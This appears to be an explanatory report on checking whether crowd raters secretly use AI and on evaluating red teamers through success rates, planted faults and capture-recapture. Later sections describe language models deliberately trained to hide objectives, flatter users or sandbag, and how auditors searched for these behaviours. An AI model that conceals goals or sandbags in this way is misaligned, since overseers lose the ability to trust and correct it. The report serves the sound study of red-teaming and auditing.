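| Share of answers written with AI | Share of flagged answers that really are AI-written |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
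| 84% | 99% |

The same arithmetic applies to vendors' claims. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* advertises a check that detects AI help "with 98.7% precision", meaning that 98.7% of the answers it flags involve AI. If the company measured that figure on a test set in which half the answers used AI, the precision would fall to about 43% where only 1% do. The check uses behaviour, such as pasting and switching tabs, rather than the text itself. It also covers only free-text questions, while about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other fixed answers.

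Human readers can still spot AI-written answers reasonably well for now. Two researchers read the answers in Xu and Malkin's survey and largely agreed about which ones looked AI-written (an alpha of 0.72). Of the people they suspected, 80% had also admitted using AI or shown suspicious pasting. But the researchers accepted the answers of 11 other people who had done one or the other.

Fast completion is a weaker sign of AI use than many reviewers assume. The 44 researchers cited it as often as writing style, but suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish early.

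### Recording and supervising the work

Typing records are stronger evidence of AI use than writing style. If someone submits 100 words after pressing 12 keys, they did not type most of them. Zhang and colleagues' typing test flagged none of the people they tested in person and all of the commercial AI agents given simple instructions.

Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, since 31% of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted at least once. Xu and Malkin therefore looked for people who both copied survey text and pasted longer passages from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once for every written question. A rater who drafts answers in another program could still be flagged, so the instructions should specify whether that is allowed.

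The more serious gap for many raters is that their work consists of clicks. A rater choosing the better of two replies clicks once, whether they thought about it or asked a chatbot. The developer can require a written reason and examine it, but a chatbot can write that too.

Blocking copy and paste can make answers worse. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of people gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation, and at least 27% may still have used AI.

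A plain request not to use AI takes almost no effort to add. When Xu and Malkin added this request on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, though the difference could be chance. The request had a clearer effect on commercial AI agents. In trials in February 2026, one agent refused every version of the survey, another refused the versions with a request for unaided human answers, and a third still sometimes completed those versions.

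Xu and Malkin suggest screen recordings as a last resort, and locked browsers like those universities use for online exams, but they tested neither. Both cover only the rater's computer, so a rater could still use a chatbot on a phone. Video identity checks can confirm that a rater is a genuine housing lawyer, but they don't stop that lawyer from asking a chatbot. All these measures add to the monitoring that data workers already complain about.

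Supervised sessions come closest to ensuring that a test score reflects the rater's own ability. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend laboratory or supervised online studies when human answers are essential and other measures aren't enough. Supervising every hour of rating would be expensive, but a developer could supervise one test and compare the score with the rater's score on hidden gold items in everyday work. People usually try harder on a test than in everyday work, so a much higher unsupervised score needs an explanation. With 40 items of similar difficulty in each setting, a rise from 60% supervised to 90% unsupervised is very unlikely to be luck, though nerves during the test or learning after it could explain the difference.

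### Judging workers over many tasks

A few people account for most AI use on Prolific, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across studies, as the companies that keep approved-worker lists do. Removing the 21 heaviest users would have cut the share of AI-assisted submissions in their data from 1% to 0.4%. But the researchers identified those 21 partly from private chat histories, which a platform doesn't have. Approval rates won't identify them either, because clients approved nearly everything.

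A single flag from a weak check means little, but flags become more useful as they accumulate. Suppose a check flags 5% of honest submissions and 50% of AI-assisted ones. Over 200 tasks, an honest worker would collect about 10 flags, and one who used AI on 30% of tasks would collect about 37, far more than an honest worker would be likely to get by chance.

This works only if false alarms occur at random. A worker who always drafts in a separate program will set off the same alarm every time and will look guilty after 200 tasks. Before removing a worker, someone should talk to them or arrange a supervised test.

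### Allowing AI and testing the result

Some developers may do better to let raters use AI and measure what the raters add to it. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 120 researchers answered a question on acceptable use. About half described cases where some AI help would be fine, such as polishing language or looking up facts, and only 14 said it was never acceptable.

To test a rater working with an AI, the developer needs gold items that the AI alone gets wrong as well as ones it gets right. Suppose an AI correctly judges 170 of 200 replies. A rater who accepts all its verdicts also scores 85%, which would pass many tests, but adds nothing to the AI's work. A rater who corrects 18 of the 30 mistakes and wrongly overturns 5 of the 170 correct verdicts scores 91.5%. The corrections show whether the rater contributes any knowledge, and the developer needs a new set of items that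 the AI gets wrong whenever the AI improves.

Letting raters use AI makes sense for questions with a checkable answer, such as the length of a notice period. It defeats the purpose when the developer wants to know what people prefer or needs independent human judgments to test an automatic judge. Both kinds of data are already at risk, since 55% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included AI help with attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal answers.

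## How can red teamers be tested when the faults are unknown?

Nobody has a full list of the faults in a new AI system, so a developer has no answer key for checking a red teamer's work. If a red teamer reports no faults, the search may have been weak or the system may be sound.

Suppose half of the systems a company tests have a serious fault, which a strong red teamer finds 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. When the tester finds nothing, the chance that the system has a fault falls from 50% to 17% if the tester is strong, but only to 44% if the tester is weak. The company therefore has to know how good the tester is before it can interpret a clean report, and it can't learn much about that from the report itself. If the tester was equally likely to be strong or weak, finding nothing raises the chance that the tester is weak from 50% to just 60%.

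### A crowd of 324 red teamers

An early, large exercise at Anthropic shows how a developer might compare red teamers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 US crowd workers talk to an AI assistant and try to make it say harmful things. At each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end, rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Of the 38,961 attacks, about 80% came from about 50 workers.

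The researchers estimated how effective each person was with a statistical model of this form:

result of an attack = effect of the AI model + effect of the attack's stated aim + effect of the recruitment platform + effect of the person + random error

Models of this kind pull the estimates for people with few attacks towards the average, because a few lucky attacks are weak evidence of skill. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to AI models at random, so nobody could raise their score by choosing an easy target. Some workers were much more effective than others. The researchers used these estimates to check that differences between workers had not distorted their comparison of AI models, but a developer could use the same method to rank red teamers.

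Such a ranking is only as reliable as its measure of success. The researchers used two measures, the workers' own ratings and a harmlessness score from a reward model. Attacks that workers rated more successful tended to produce replies with lower harmlessness scores, but the scores varied widely among attacks with the same rating. The two measures were also not independent, because the reward model was trained on the workers' choices of the more harmful reply.

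Three reviewers then judged each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original red teamer was low, with a kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, kappa rose to 0.49. It was slightly higher among the reviewers alone, at 0.55, which is a reason not to let red teamers grade themselves.

### Why counting successes rewards easy attacks

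The workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, regardless of how useful their attacks were. Some reused one sentence, changing a few words each time. This is a quick way to complete tasks, and perhaps to record successes, but the developer learns little from it.

Even a large number of attacks can leave whole areas untested. Nobody in the crowd tried to misuse the AI models' ability to write code. In their own informal tests, the researchers also found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data.

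*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red teaming exercises and found a similar pattern. Crowd workers with limited time tended to stay in areas where harmful replies were easy to get, while teams of chosen experts explored other risks in more detail. The experts also had more time and fewer restrictions, so their expertise may explain only part of the difference.

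Here are two invented testers who each make 50 attacks:

| | Successful attacks | Success rate | Different faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A | 40 | 80% | 1 |
| Tester B | 5 | 10% | 5 |

Tester B has told the developer more, unless A's one fault is far more serious than all of B's. A developer could therefore count different faults, weight serious ones more heavily and give extra credit for those nobody else found. But someone has to decide whether two successful attacks reveal the same fault, because two prompts that produce the same dangerous advice might exploit one weakness or two.

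Logging failed attacks also helps, because a reviewer can then see where a tester looked. The developer can keep testers from concentrating on easy areas by assigning each tester a rule to attack, as STAR did.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

Published work usually measures attackers by their attack success rate, the share of harmful goals they achieve. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 explain why differences in this rate may have little to do with skill. All three used automated attacks, so they don't measure how much the same problems distort comparisons between people.

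One problem is that success rates depend on the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first method generated 392 replies to each harmful request and submitted the best one for judgment, while the second generated only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

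The researchers then sent each of a set of unaltered harmful requests to a language model 50 times. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for its best method on the same model, though it used a different judge. Persistence could look like skill among human red teamers in the same way. If two testers' attacks each work 5% of the time, the one who tries each request once will succeed on 5% of them, and the one who tries each 50 times will succeed on 92%.

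Errors by the judge, whether a person or a program, can also create a difference. If a is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × a + (share of failures the judge counts as successes) × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to overcount successes on one system and undercount them on the other. Two equally successful red teamers could likewise get different scores if the judge misreads the kind of reply that one of them usually gets.

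Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 did not define harm. They then applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 replies, half from each of two language models. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. The judges disagreed on 112 replies, including 39 of the 48 that a human labeller considered successful attacks.

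Finally, a red teamer's results depend on the instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises in 45 ways and had an AI attacker produce 22,500 attacks from them. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not, though other features of the original instructions may explain part of that gap. The area of harm named in the instructions affected success almost as much as which AI model was attacked. If human red teamers respond to instructions similarly, one who finds few harms may have had poor instructions.

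A fair comparison of red teamers would give them the same system, instructions, time and number of tries. Someone who doesn't know who made each attack would judge the results against a written definition of success. This method suits a dedicated test better than everyday work, where a developer may only want an example of something going wrong, such as a dangerous reply, however many attempts it takes to get one.

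### Planting faults

The developer can create a partial answer key by planting faults. In 1972 the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed this as a way to estimate how many errors remain in a program. The testers don't know which faults are planted. If they find planted and real faults at the same rate, then

planted faults found / all planted faults = real faults found / all real faults

Suppose a developer plants 20 faults in a copy of a chatbot, and the testers find 12 of them along with 30 real ones. They have found 60% of the planted faults, so the 30 should be about 60% of all the real faults. The estimate is therefore 30 × 20 / 12 = 50 real faults, with 20 still to be found.

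The estimate is rough even if the assumption holds. With only 20 planted faults, the testers' true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which would leave between 8 and 48 real faults undiscovered.

A wrong assumption can do more damage. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, compares it to estimating how many trout are in a lake by tagging another kind of fish, the chub. This works only if both are equally easy to catch. The next table shows how the estimate changes if the testers find 60% of the planted faults but real ones are harder to find:

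| Share of real faults that testers find | Real faults in total | Real faults remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 45% | 67 | 37 |
| 30% | 100 | 70 |

Planted faults should therefore appear only in some circumstances, as many real ones do. Any tester would notice that a chatbot insults every user, so finding that fault wouldn't show skill. The testers also shouldn't know what kinds of fault to expect. The textbook chapter warns that the estimate is worthless if testers design their tests to detect the planted faults, just as it would be if fishermen used special bait for the tagged fish.

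A developer can assess testers by planting faults, without estimating the number of real ones. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, uses the share of planted faults found so far to measure how effective the testing is. The same share can serve as a red teamer's score, but telling two testers apart takes many planted faults. If one tester finds 12 of 20 and another finds 6, the first is probably better, but two equally skilled testers would differ by that much about one time in ten.

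### Comparing two independent teams

When planting realistic faults is too difficult, the developer can have two teams search the same system separately and count the findings they share. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Suppose team 1 finds 20 faults, team 2 finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. Team 2 found half of the faults that team 1 found. If it also found half of all the faults, its 15 findings imply a total of 30. In general,

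total faults = (faults found by team 1 × faults found by team 2) / faults found by both

The two teams found 25 different faults between them, so about 5 remain. The overlap also measures each team's skill without planted faults. Team 2 caught 10 of the 20 faults team 1 found (50%), and team 1 caught 10 of the 15 team 2 found (67%).

Software engineers have used the method to decide whether to inspect a program or document again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a review which found that inspections catch only 57% of defects on average. In their simulations of two-person code inspections, Chapman's version of the method was the best guide to whether to reinspect. This version allows for inspectors of different ability. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which in the example gives 21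 × 16 / 11 − 1, or about 29.5. It also works when the lists have nothing in common, whereas the simple formula would divide by zero.

The method usually underestimates how many faults remain, because some are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 20 easy faults, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each team finds 20 faults, and about 16 appear on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 24, which suggests that the teams have found nearly all the faults, when about 16 of the 40 remain. Each team also appears to have found over 80% of the faults, when it found half. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam describe the same bias in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* and propose correcting it using experience from earlier inspections. For four or more inspectors, *Quantitative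 Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* recommends a version that allows for faults of unequal difficulty.

Red teams can also violate the assumption of independence. If two teams start from the same published list of attacks, they will find the same faults and miss the same ones. If one team is made up of chemists and the other of lawyers, they may have almost no findings in common, and the estimate will be too high.

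### Hidden faults in AI models

Researchers have begun to plant faults in AI models and test whether people or programs can find them. In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not want, and trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that searched for the objective found it.

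Later tests have used AI systems as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring one country's interests. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in statistical models that predict stroke patients' outcomes.

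| Test | Who searched | Result | How natural the faults were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Four human teams | Three teams found the fault | One artificial objective |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent | Success in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat, and 58.0% with the best extra tool | Artificial and perhaps easier to find than natural ones, though some resembled known problems such as flattery |
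| Liu and Yang | An AI model, GPT-6 Astra | Success in 69 of 72 attempts (96%) | Artificial, mostly large, and of three kinds named in the instructions |

The game with human teams comes closest to testing red teamers, but it had only four teams and one fault, too few to tell much about skill. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%.

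In tests on the 56 language models, the AI agent using ordinary chat identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Averaged across tools, its success rate also ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model and taught the model to hide it. A red teamer's score would therefore depend heavily on which faults the developer planted and how. Planting several kinds of fault in more than one way reduces that dependence.

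Liu and Yang also wrote a simple program to look for the three announced kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. Their AI auditor's high score may therefore reflect a thorough search for familiar problems, and doesn't show that the auditor would recognise a new kind. A developer who tells red teamers what to look for will face the same uncertainty about them.

A test should count false alarms as well. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent ten guesses per attempt and counted a success if any of them was right, so wrong guesses carried no penalty. Liu and Yang included eight models without planted flaws, and their auditor still listed problems in 21 of 24 attempts on these. Across all the models, 60% of the reported problems that they could check failed the check, though most of the failures described real effects that were too small to pass. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black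 and colleagues, 2025), the human team also raised false alarms, at first flagging all three clean models. It classified only one of five models correctly at first, then improved to two.

But a problem reported in a supposedly clean model may be real, since the model may have faults that nobody planted. A developer should try to reproduce each reported problem before counting it against the tester.

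A developer can test new red teamers on older versions of its own models, which contain faults that staff or users discovered later. These faults arose naturally, so the test avoids the artificiality of planted ones. However, a red teamer may have read about the well-known faults, and the ones that people discovered were probably easier to find.

### Certificates and domain experts

Penetration testers try to break into computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A practical exam for them can work much like a planted-fault test. The examiner sets up practice systems with known flaws and certifies candidates who exploit enough of them. A developer hiring a stranger can learn more from such a certificate than from a job title, because everyone who holds one has done the work and met the same standard.

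An exam can cover only flaws that the examiner already knows about, and candidates can prepare for those. It is also too short to show much about whether they will keep looking for new attacks after a week of failures. Skill at breaking into computers may not carry over to judging a chatbot's medical or legal advice.

Developers who recruit domain experts are trying to find red teamers who can tell whether an answer is correct. Ganguli and colleagues found that some crowd workers asked the AI for dangerous technical instructions without any sign that they could tell whether the answers would work. Wan and colleagues noticed the same limit in their labelling. Someone with programming experience can judge whether code works, but may accept an invented claim about a country they don't know.

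Red teaming has no settled practice on which qualifications to require. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods, which required anything from no expertise to a professional licence. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming and called for guidelines on it, but its definition did not specify who should take part besides the developers, as Feffer and colleagues pointed out in 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

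Subject knowledge and skill at attacking models cover different parts of a red teamer's job. A housing lawyer will recognise a wrong notice period but may not know how to make a chatbot give one. A skilled attacker may get one on the first try without realising it is wrong. A developer can pair the two and test them separately, giving the lawyer gold items on tenancy law and the attacker a system with planted faults.
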